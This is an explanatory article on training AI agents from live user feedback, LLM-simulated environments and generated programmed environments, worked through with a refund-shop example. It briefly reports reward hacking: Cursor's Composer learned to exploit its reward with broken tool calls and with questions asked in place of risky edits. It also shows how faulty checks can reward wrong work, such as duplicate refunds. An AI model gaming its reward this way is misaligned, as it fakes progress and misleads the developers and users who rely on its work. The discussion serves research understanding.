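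Large batches are necessary because each reaction carries little information. Suppose users keep 51% of the edits made in one style and 50% of those made in another. With 100 edits of each, chance typically shifts the difference by about seven points, far more than the real difference of one point. With 20,000 of each, chance shifts it by about half a point. Small batches can also do lasting damage. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, agents that learned from users' reactions had at most six attempts to train on in the first night. For seven of the twenty agents, those attempts included a failed one, and six of those seven agents ended with a score of 3 or less out of 100.

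Cursor tested the result with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares them. It reports these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and the post gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals or starting rates. Cursor has enough traffic that a 2% change could easily be more than chance. Its meaning for users is less certain, because keeping edits and complaining less are close to the behavior that the training rewards. Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways, by making broken tool calls and by asking questions instead of making risky edits. A count of the bugs found a month later would be stronger evidence of better code.

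### Purchases and corrections in a shopping agent

Turning a correction into a single number throws away most of what the user said. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, keep more of it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The chatbot says yes and then adds the rest of a sentence, and the user objects. The method shows the same model this objection and recalculates the probability of every token in the original reply:

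Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Here x is the conversation before the reply, o is the user's objection, yᵢ is the i-th token of the reply and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the tokens before it. The model gives the surplus words a lower probability when the objection is in its context, so their score is negative and training makes them rarer. The method uses no reward model or rater.

Training on 14,000 real chatbot conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9% and did not lower its scores on any of the other benchmarks. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on difficult maths and coding questions.

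*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar method with rewards from purchases. It uses logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com, to train Qwen3-8B to do the same job.

To learn from purchases, they kept about 7,000 sessions in which the customer bought something. The model wrote five replies to each request, each with a ranked list of products, and was trained with GRPO to place the purchased item near the top. The reward was 1/log₂(rank + 1), or 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. A reply got 0 if the item was outside the top ten and −1 if the format was wrong.

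For the corrections, another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, read what the customer did after each reply, classified the feedback and explained what had probably gone wrong. Of the about 8,200 cases this produced, only 673 were explicit criticism. In 5,413, the customer added a requirement that the agent could have inferred, and the rest were plain rejections or comparisons between products.

On-policy distillation then turned each case into training. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher. Here both start as the same model, but the teacher also sees the original reply, the customer's reaction and the explanation. The student writes a fresh reply without that help, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training minimises

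L = (1/N) Σⱼ KL(studentⱼ ‖ teacherⱼ)

where studentⱼ and teacherⱼ are the probabilities that the two give to the possible tokens at position j, and N is the length of the reply. The method is on-policy because the student writes the text, so the teacher's guidance applies to mistakes that the student actually makes. A purchase gives one number for a whole reply, while this gives guidance at every token.

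| Training | Purchased item ranked first | Purchased item in top ten | Customer's problem resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | about 54.5% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Corrections only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Corrections, then purchases | 42.0% | 86.0% | 59.2% |
| Purchases, then corrections | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Training on purchases mostly improved the rankings, while training on corrections mostly improved the replies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is better to learn from reliable outcomes first and refine the details afterwards. A simpler explanation may be that training on corrections barely changes the rankings, so it does little harm when it comes last, whereas training on purchases afterwards seems to undo a little of what the agent learned from corrections. The gap between the two orders is small, at about eight of the 812 test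 cases in the last column and one session in 698 for the item ranked first.

The last column also depends on DeepSeek-V3.2, which both labelled the feedback and judged the new replies. In one case, a customer wanted an outfit that would arrive that day, and the original agent offered sets due the next day. The customer left without replying or buying, which the pipeline recorded as a complete rejection. The retrained model recommended sets from two of the same brands and said they supported express delivery, and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed this reply. A real customer would be a better judge of whether the outfit arrived in time. All the tests used old logs, so they can't show whether the retrained agent would sell more or satisfy more people.

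### Keeping preferences in memory

Some of what customers reveal applies only to them. If one wants refunds as store credit and another wants them on her card, no single change to the weights can suit both. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) store each user's preferences as short notes instead of changing the weights. The agent looks up the relevant notes before it acts and, if they don't settle the matter, asks the user. If the user corrects it afterwards, it rewrites the note.

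They tested this with simulated users who wanted particular objects fetched or put away, and whose preferences changed halfway through. The figures are success rates on new tasks, without any further feedback:

| Agent | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

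The agent that only asked questions ended up performing worse than the one without memory. Once it had a high-confidence note, it stopped asking, so it never found out that the note was out of date.

A note can take effect on the next task, and the shop can read or delete it, but it helps only one customer. It therefore suits something like a customer's preference for store credit. Reading the refund rules before deciding applies to every customer, including new ones, so the refund agent should learn it through training that changes its weights.

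### Late feedback

Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages from the user, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work. It will also make credit assignment harder, since one judgment may have to cover three hours of tool calls.

Late feedback also conflicts with the need for fresh data. If a customer disputes a refund after ten days, a company on a five-hour cycle could already have released 48 newer checkpoints. The company can wait for the dispute and train off-policy, or train sooner on a signal that may be wrong, such as the customer's last message. Kongsilp suggests using returned goods and cancelled bookings to reveal failures that users couldn't see at the time, but has not tested this. A cautious company could train on the fast signal and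 use later disputes to check whether that signal still predicts them.

### Experimenting on users

The best argument for training an agent on live use is that it avoids the error introduced by simulating users. It also adapts the agent to the people who use it, and Jackson and colleagues hope to use this to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Cursor still uses simulation, however. It trained the later Composer 2.5 by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its own coding software, according to the article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

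The objection is that users become test subjects. Reinforcement learning has to try different actions to find out which are better, so some users will get the worse ones. Evaluation suites catch only the regressions that developers thought to test for, and users encounter the others. With a coding agent this is often tolerable, because a programmer can read an edit and undo it. But the refund agent moves money, and the shop may not recover the refunds that a bad checkpoint issues by mistake. Live training looks much easier to defend where users can see and reverse what the agent did.

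Consent is a separate problem. Liu and Kleine Buening both used the public WildChat logs, which came from people who shared their conversations in exchange for free access to a chatbot. Cursor's post on Composer doesn't discuss consent, and a person who uses Auto has not picked a particular model, let alone a checkpoint that is a few hours old.

Conversations also contain private information, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on them may leak it. The JD.com researchers anonymised their logs, and Kongsilp studied small models partly because they can learn on the user's own device, without data having to leave it. A refund conversation may include a name, an address and part of a card number. The shop can delete these from its database on request, but it can't remove their influence from trained weights as easily, so it should strip them out before training.

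## Environments simulated by a language model

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, explain why it is hard to train an agent in a programmed environment, such as a working copy of the shop's website. Attempts take many steps, each step requires a lot of computation, and the agent usually finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. Existing environments offer a small, fixed set of tasks, and adding more requires experts to check that each one is feasible. Some actions, such as deleting an item from a website, are irreversible, and most environments have no reliable way to reset.

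Chen and colleagues ran into these problems with WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate working copies of an online shop, a forum and other sites. Despite extensive engineering, they could keep only four servers running, which limited them to four attempts at a time. After each pass through the tasks, they restarted the servers and reset the sites by hand. Some attempts did not run properly, and the benchmark's checker scored some tasks incorrectly. Sixteen attempts at each of the 647 training tasks would take 2,588 rounds on four servers, or about nine days if each attempt lasted five minutes.

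A language-model simulator doesn't need these servers, so developers can run as many copies as their computing power allows and reset a copy just by starting a new prompt. But the simulator's predictions may be wrong.

### Inside DreamGym

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, call their system DreamGym. Its simulator is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. The simulator works with simplified text, so for a shopping site it lists what is on the page and leaves out the page's code.

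At each step, the simulator receives the agent's latest action and the history of the attempt, so an order cancelled at step three should still be cancelled at step nine. It also receives the task, which helps it determine whether an action achieves anything, and a few similar past experiences from a store called the replay buffer. The software finds these experiences by turning each situation and action pair into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the stored experiences whose vectors are closest in direction to the current one.

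The simulator reasons in writing about what the action would do, then produces the next observation and a reward:

(history, action, task, retrieved experiences) → reasoning → (next observation, reward)

Suppose the refund agent tries to send $40 to a card that the customer didn't pay with. The history contains the card she used, and one of the retrieved experiences contains the error message that the shop's software gives in such cases. The simulator reasons that the call will fail and writes a similar error. It also predicts the reward, which is 1 at the final step if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise.

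The simulator learns by imitation from recorded trajectories. For each recorded step, a stronger language model first writes an explanation of why the action led to the observation and reward that followed. Training then minimises

L = − log P(explanation | situation, action, context) − log P(next observation | situation, action, explanation, context)

averaged over the recorded steps, where the context is the history and the retrieved experiences. The first term trains the simulator to write the explanation, and the second trains it to make a prediction that follows from it.

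The replay buffer starts with real trajectories, and DreamGym keeps adding those the agent produces in simulation. This keeps the retrieved examples close to what the current agent does, but it could also entrench mistakes. If the simulator generates an error message that the real shop never gives, that message may later be retrieved as an example for the simulator to follow.

DreamGym also generates new tasks. The simulator writes variations on existing tasks, chosen by how much the agent's rewards on them vary:

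V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where r₁ to rₙ are the rewards from n attempts at the task and r̄ is their average. If the rewards are all 0 or 1 and the agent succeeds in a share p of attempts, V equals p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, 0.19 when twelve of sixteen do, 0.06 when fifteen do, and zero when all succeed or all fail. A task that the agent always completes has nothing left to teach it, and one that it always fails may be impossible. The rule can go wrong, however, if the simulator can't tell whether a task is complete. Its verdicts may then be close to random, so the rewards split about evenly and the task gets nearly the top score. A cap on the share of generated tasks in each round limits the harm.

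### DreamGym's results

Chen and colleagues trained three agents in three environments, using both GRPO and PPO. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and the WebArena test used 165 tasks. They compared training on 80,000 real steps, training only in simulation, and training in simulation followed by 5,000 real steps. The figures are success rates in the original environments:

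| Environment and agent | GRPO, real only | GRPO, simulation only | GRPO, simulation then real | PPO, real only | PPO, simulation only | PPO, simulation then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real steps for the agent | 80,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1% | 59.3% | 70.5% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 64.2% | 58.1% | 63.9% |
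| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 68.3% | 72.1% | 68.1% | 65.0% | 73.7% |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 47.0% | 40.5% | 49.1% |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% | 72.9% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 71.0% | 82.4% | 81.1% | 72.7% | 79.9% |
| WebArena, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 6.7% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| WebArena, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
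| WebArena, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 7.3% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Chen and colleagues describe training in simulation alone as on a par with real training in WebShop and ALFWorld. That is fair for WebShop, where agents trained in simulation scored an average of 1.7 points lower, but generous for ALFWorld, where they scored 5.6 points lower.

On WebArena, agents trained only in simulation beat those trained in the real environment in every comparison, with success rates between 9.1% and 14.5%. Chen and colleagues write that these agents exceed 30%, which is inconsistent with the rates in their table. In the abstract, they instead claim an improvement of over 30% on all baselines. This is correct as a relative gain, since the smallest improvement, from 7.3% to 10.0%, is 37%. The best agent completed only about 24 of the 165 tasks. The real training also ran on four servers with an unreliable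 checker, so the result shows that simulation is useful where real practice works badly.

Agents trained first in simulation and then in the real environment outscored agents trained only in the real environment in 15 of the 18 comparisons. In the other three, the differences were small (0.3, 0.3 and 1.2 points). The largest gain on WebShop was ten points. This is the most useful result for a company that can do some training in the real environment. On WebArena, though, the real-environment training lowered the scores of two of the six agents that had trained in simulation.

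The zero in the table counts only the agent's own real steps. Chen and colleagues trained the simulator on 3,600 real trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. A trajectory often has about ten steps, so the simulator used roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment. If these are included, the combined method used between half and three-quarters as much real data as the agents trained on 80,000 steps. The simulator's data is easier to get, since it can come from old records and other agents. Much of the WebArena data came from agents on the public leaderboard. The simulator may also need less data, since an agent still passed 50% on WebShop when its simulator was trained on 10,000 steps.

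Chen and colleagues removed one part at a time to find out what each contributes. Without the reasoning step, success fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. It fell to 57.3% and 7.3% without the task generator, and to 59.2% and 9.7% without the replay buffer. When GPT-4o judged the simulated trajectories, those made without reasoning contained less information and more false statements, and those made without the history were less consistent.

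Some of what the agents learned carried over to other websites. Agents that practised in the WebShop simulation did better on WebArena than agents trained by imitation on WebArena itself, and the reverse also held. Performance dropped sharply when agents that had practised on either simulated website were tested on ALFWorld's household tasks.

### Simulation by prompting alone

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a system that prompts existing models, GPT-5 and o4-mini, to simulate the environment. It does not use a specially trained simulator.

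The supervised version of Simia starts from about 5,000 recorded trajectories of airline and retail customer service. A language model discards any that are incomplete, illogical or badly formatted. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives one of the remaining trajectories, along with the tools and rules, and writes an entire new attempt in one go, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Ordinary code repairs formatting errors and discards attempts that use tools that don't exist. Li, Inan and colleagues turned the 5,000 trajectories into 90,000 this way.

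The simulator has no database to consult. In one example, an agent requests the details of a customer who has a flight reservation. The reference material doesn't include these details, so the simulator reasons that it should make up plausible ones. It invents an email address and a date of birth, and lists the reservation already mentioned in the conversation.

Training on these invented records raised Qwen3-8B's score on the airline tasks of τ²-bench from 16.0% to 46.7%. A version also trained on synthetic data for office and computer tasks reached 47.7%. On retail tasks, the score rose from 31.6% to 51.9%. Training on the original 5,000 trajectories alone gave 22.7% on airline tasks and 48.7% on retail, so the synthetic data accounts for most of the airline gain but little of the retail gain.

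GPT-5 and o4-mini also wrote the agent's side of these attempts, and both do well on the benchmark themselves, scoring 58.0% and 57.0% on airline tasks. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from imitating stronger agents, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the value of the simulated environment.

The reinforcement-learning version is a more direct test, because the agent makes its own attempts. o4-mini predicts the result of each action and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. Reinforcement learning after supervised training added only 2.3 points on airline tasks and one point on retail tasks.

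Training in a simulated environment helped more on OfficeBench, a set of tasks involving several office applications. Qwen2.5-7B started at 57.8% on tasks with two applications and 27.3% on tasks with three. Reinforcement learning in the real environment raised these scores to 60.8% and 28.6%, while training in the simulated one raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%. Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the advantage to more helpful error messages. In one case, the real software returned only a fixed message that the action had failed, while the simulator returned a message that the proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the mistake.

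This surprising finding suggests that less realistic practice can sometimes teach an agent more. But the prompt for the OfficeBench simulator included the data for each task, such as the contents of the test files, so the result is weaker evidence for the paper's main claim that a model can simulate an environment without seeing its data.

### How errors build up

A simulator's mistakes remain in the history from which it makes its next prediction. Suppose it gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that a trajectory of twenty steps contains no error is

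0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or 54%, and for fifty steps it is 22%. To get 90% of twenty-step trajectories entirely right, the simulator would need about 99.5% accuracy at each step.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the simulator wrongly reports that the parcel arrived twelve days ago, it may keep using that date for the rest of the attempt, and the agent will practise the wrong decision. Errors may also cluster in difficult trajectories, which would leave more of the others entirely correct than calculated.

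DreamGym comes with a theorem about how much simulator errors can cost. Leaving aside how it measures the gain in simulation, it has the form

real gain ≥ simulated gain − update penalty − 2 [ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the simulator's largest reward error at any step, and ε_P is the largest gap between the simulated and real probabilities of what an action leads to. R_max is the largest possible reward for a step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The update penalty grows with how far the policy moves. Errors in predicted observations are divided by (1 − γ)² because they can occur at any step and then affect all later ones.

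With γ at 0.95 and R_max at 1, an ε_P of 1% subtracts 15.2 from the guaranteed gain. If the agent can earn only a single reward of 1 at the end, it can't improve by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees no improvement at that level of error. Chen and colleagues expect both errors to be very small in practice. The bound also assumes the worst case throughout, so an agent can still improve a great deal without the guarantee, as theirs did.

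### Measured accuracy

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such simulators are. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on trajectories produced by GPT-4o, using 40,000 for each of three text-based worlds and 70,000 for WebShop. The three worlds include SciWorld, which involves science experiments, and TextWorld, a text adventure game. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched both the real observation and the reward.

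The researchers also checked whether plans that worked in the simulator worked in the real environment. Seven agents attempted tasks in the simulator, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. They calculated a consistency ratio by dividing the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator succeeded as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

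| Environment | Steps right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Steps right, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

A small model trained on the environment was far more accurate than a strong general model given three examples in its prompt. This is evidence against relying on prompting alone, at least where exact results matter.

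In TextWorld, the consistency ratio is much higher than multiplying step accuracies together would suggest. With 70.6% of steps right, only one twenty-step trajectory in a thousand would be free of errors, yet the ratio is 0.92. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, so many predictions counted as wrong differ from the real text only in wording. The tasks were also easy, since agents completed nearly all of them in the real game.

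WebShop is harder because a simulator can't predict which of more than a million products a search will return. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The refund shop could similarly retrieve real order records and have the simulator predict only what happens next.

The averages don't show how often an attempt succeeds in the simulator but fails in the real environment. GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the TextWorld simulator, but when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game, only 69% of the attempts succeeded. In reinforcement learning, the agent would have earned the full reward for the other 31% too.

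Weaker agents generally had lower consistency ratios, because they took actions that were rare in the GPT-4o trajectories used to train the simulator. An agent at the start of training is likely to have the same problem. In SciWorld, Li, Wang and colleagues replaced 4,000 of GPT-4o's trajectories with 1,000 from each of four agents. The consistency ratio of GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

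Simulated experience can replace some real experience. In SciWorld, 1,000 successful trajectories from the simulator were about as useful as 1,000 real ones for training another agent by imitation. Combining the two sets worked better than using either alone.

### Larger simulators and harder practice

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen models, describes a much larger simulator. The developers trained it on more than 10 million real trajectories, covering web search, programming, phones and four other kinds of environment. GPT-5.2 scored 2,170 of the simulator's predictions for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness by comparing them with what the real environments had returned. The largest version, with 397 billion weights, averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The Qwen simulator scored 68.5 on software engineering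 but only 37.8 on search.

Models generally did best on format and consistency and worst on factual accuracy. Simulated observations therefore tend to look right even when their content is wrong, so the errors are hard to spot for both the agent and anyone reading its trajectories.

Practice in this imperfect simulator still helped. The Qwen team used it to create 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent platform, and trained a 35-billion-weight agent in them. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of such tasks, and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model not trained as a simulator, simulated the environments instead, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8. The quality of the simulator matters, though the Qwen team was evaluating its own product.

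A simulator can also follow instructions to make practice harder. The Qwen team had it return incomplete results, intermittent errors and long lists split over several pages, so the agent had to make further calls. For search, it created fictional worlds whose facts exist nowhere else, so the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to learn to search. Agents trained under controlled simulation scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine.

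For the refund agent, the shop could ask the simulator for an order lookup that times out, or for two customers with the same name. The shop would have to specify the starting situation in detail, because the Qwen team found that accuracy and the benefit to the agent both decline otherwise.

### Agents that predict the consequences of their actions

The methods so far use one model as the environment and another as the agent. A single model can also learn both to act and to predict what its actions will do.

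Early Experience, the October 2025 method in which agents try their own actions at points along expert trajectories, has two versions. Implicit world modelling trains the agent to predict what followed each action. In self-reflection, a strong language model compares the results of the agent's action with the results of the expert's and explains why the expert's action was better. The agent then learns to reproduce that reasoning. Both versions also train the agent to imitate the expert.

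On familiar kinds of ALFWorld tasks, its developers reported a success rate of 78.1% for imitation alone, 82.8% with implicit world modelling and 82.0% with self-reflection. On unfamiliar ones, the figures were 64.1%, 70.3% and 71.1%. When *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) repeated the comparison, the average gain over imitation was less than one point. Its imitation baseline was stronger, leaving less room for improvement. Self-reflection still added nearly five points on the unfamiliar tasks.

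Both versions need an expert's trajectories. Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML), the method that paper proposes, avoids this by having the agent practise prediction on its own attempts:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times in the environment, and the software splits the attempts into steps. Each step consists of the history, an action and the observation that followed.
2. The agent sees the history and the action, reasons about what will happen, and predicts the observation.
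3. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector that represents its meaning, processes both the prediction and the real observation.
4. The prediction earns a reward of 1 if the two vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the agent's weights.

In symbols, the reward is

r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ô), E(o)) < d, and 0 otherwise

where ô is the predicted observation, o is the real one, E is the embedding model, cos measures how similar the directions of the two vectors are, and d is a threshold. If the refund agent predicts "the payment was refused because the card has expired" and the shop's software returns "error: card expired", the prediction can earn the reward even though the words differ.

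The training data leaves out most of the easy cases. A separate model is trained on a tenth of the data to predict observations, then predicts each remaining step ten times. Only one in ten of the steps it consistently gets right goes into the training data.

The following results are averages of three runs. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench. "Task reward" means the usual reward for completing the task.

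| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Predicting the exact text of observations | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Exact text, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Imitation of an expert | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Early Experience, implicit world modelling | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Early Experience, self-reflection | 83.3% | 45.0% |

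On τ²-bench, practising prediction helped about as much as training on the task reward, even though it didn't reward the agent for serving the customer. Using both scored 5.7 points higher than using the task reward alone. One reason may be that the agent learned more about how its tools work. The share of its tool calls that were invalid, for example because they named a tool that didn't exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

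A control experiment supports this explanation. An agent rewarded only for using the right format improved to just 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-bench, so exposure to the environment and better formatting account for little of the gain. Predicting the exact text made agents worse, probably because it trains them to reproduce details of the text, such as the layout of a database record, that don't affect what to do next.

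RWML's results depend heavily on how it selects and scores training data. When training kept all the easy cases, the ALFWorld score fell to 2.9%. About 43% of the untrained agent's actions there were invalid, so it learned to predict the resulting errors and little else. Replacing the embedding model with a language model that judged each prediction as right or wrong lowered the score to 14.5%, partly because the judge sometimes rewarded bad predictions. The method also needs an agent that is already capable, since Qwen2.5-7B gained little from it on τ²-bench.

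RWML still needs an environment that returns true results, so practice can still be slow or dangerous. But the agent learns more from each attempt, because it can learn from every step even if the attempt fails. The refund shop's service logs are already suitable training data, since they record a result after every tool call, although the experiments used attempts collected for the purpose. On τ²-bench, some of the observations are messages from a simulated customer, so the agent also learns to predict another language model's messages.

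## Programmed environments and simulated users

When the agent issues a refund in a programmed environment, the code adds a row to a table in the practice database. Every later lookup reads that row, so a lookup at step nine can't contradict a refund from step three unless the code has a bug. When the attempt ends, a checker program compares the database with what the task required and computes the reward. Restoring a copy of the original database resets the environment.

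### The refund shop as a program

A practice version of the refund shop needs only a few tables:

| Table | What each row records |
|---|---|
| customers | name, email address |
| orders | customer, item, price, card used, delivery date |
| refunds | order, amount, card, date |
| handovers | order, reason for passing it to a human |

The agent reaches these tables only through tools, which let it find a customer by email address, fetch an order along with any refunds on it, read the refund rules, issue a refund, and hand over to a human. The refund tool should reject an order number that doesn't exist, but it should let the agent break the thirty-day rule by refunding a parcel that arrived forty-five days ago. If the code blocked late refunds, the agent could attempt every refund and would never have to learn the rule. The shop's date also has to stay fixed, or a kettle delivered twelve days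 ago will be too old to refund by next month.

Suppose the cracked kettle is order 1042. With D₀ for the database before the attempt and D₁ for the database after it, the check could be

R = 1 if the only change from D₀ to D₁ is a new $40 refund on order 1042 to the customer's own card, and 0 otherwise

This catches the mistake that raters tend to miss, a payment to a stranger's card in the middle of a friendly conversation. In the late parcel task, the agent should change nothing. Because an agent that crashes would also change nothing, the check has to look for a refusal in the messages too.

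A check like this can reject correct work. Suppose the practice database already contains a refund for order 1042 from that same morning. An agent sees it, tells the customer that her money is on its way, and issues no new refund. Because the check requires a new refund, this agent scores 0, while an agent that refunds her again scores 1. Training on these scores would make duplicate refunds more common.

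### A thousand generated environments

Hand-built environments are scarce, and τ²-bench has only three. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 of them, in five stages:

1. **Scenarios.** Starting from 100 popular websites, GPT-5 proposes more applications. A filter keeps those whose users create and change records, so a shop qualifies but a news site doesn't. Software then removes near-duplicates and caps crowded categories such as online shopping.
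2. **Tasks.** GPT-5 writes ten specific tasks for each application. The agent must be able to do them all through tool calls, on behalf of a user who has already logged in.
3. **Database.** It works out which tables the tasks need and fills them with records that make every task possible. The average environment has 18.5 tables and 129 records.
4. **Tools.** It specifies the tools first and then writes the code, because going straight to code often produced inconsistent tools. The average is 35 tools and about 2,000 lines.
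5. **Checks.** For each task, it writes code that compares the database before and after the attempt and reports the relevant changes.

Software runs the generated code and returns any error message to GPT-5, which gets up to five tries. More than 85% of the components worked on the first try, and the process cost about $57 per hundred environments. A similar project, *Agent-World* (2026), uses an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, for the same job.

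These tests accept a database even if up to a tenth of its tables or sample records fail, and they catch code that crashes but not code that runs and does the wrong thing. When Wang and colleagues used two models to inspect 100 of the environments, GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83. By the models' respective estimates, bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible. An impossible task mostly wastes computing power, since GRPO provides no training signal when all sixteen attempts score zero, but a faulty check that passes some wrong attempts does more harm because it rewards them.

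Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues have GPT-5, rather than code, make the final decision. It reads both the trajectory and the check's report, then awards 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. In one case, an agent's attempt to create a routine left the database unchanged. A strict check would have failed the agent, but the trajectory showed that it had succeeded. In another, an agent created a duplicate event and added a session to the duplicate. Every tool call worked, so a judge that read only the trajectory might have passed the agent, but the check showed that the intended event hadn't changed.

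Wang and colleagues trained agents of three sizes with rewards from code alone, a judge alone, or both combined, and tested them on three benchmarks. The combination came first or tied for first in all nine comparisons. The judge alone did better than code alone in six of the nine, although Wang and colleagues describe code alone as an improvement on the judge. A person writing checks for a single shop could probably make them more reliable than GPT-5's.

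### Results on outside benchmarks

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the environments. As a comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 predicting the results of each action. They also tested agents trained with EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 programmed environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, and MCP-Universe uses real services such as maps and financial data. The figures are overall scores in per cent:

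| Benchmark and agent size | Untrained | GPT-5 as environment | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4 billion weights | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4 billion | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8 billion | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
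| MCP-Universe, 4 billion | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe, 8 billion | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe, 14 billion | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

Agents trained in programmed environments beat those trained on GPT-5's predictions in all nine rows, and in four rows the agents trained on predictions did worse than untrained ones. Simulation worked much better in DreamGym, but DreamGym's simulator had learned from thousands of real trajectories, while GPT-5 had no such training here. The result is therefore mainly evidence against simulation by prompting alone.

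The gains are smaller on long tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter agent improved by 26.7 points on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 points on those that needed the most. The smallest agent's gain on MCP-Universe seems to be one extra task. EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench, though Wang and colleagues suspect the tasks it started from overlap with that benchmark.

For the refund agent, the gaps in the training are more worrying. None of the environments include situations in which the agent should refuse, and a malformed tool call earns a reward of −1, which Wang and colleagues think pushes agents towards using tools even when they shouldn't. On the BFCLv3 questions that test for this, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. Every user has already logged in, so the agent never practises checking who the customer is. A shop that used these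 environments would have to add cases involving late parcels and impostors.

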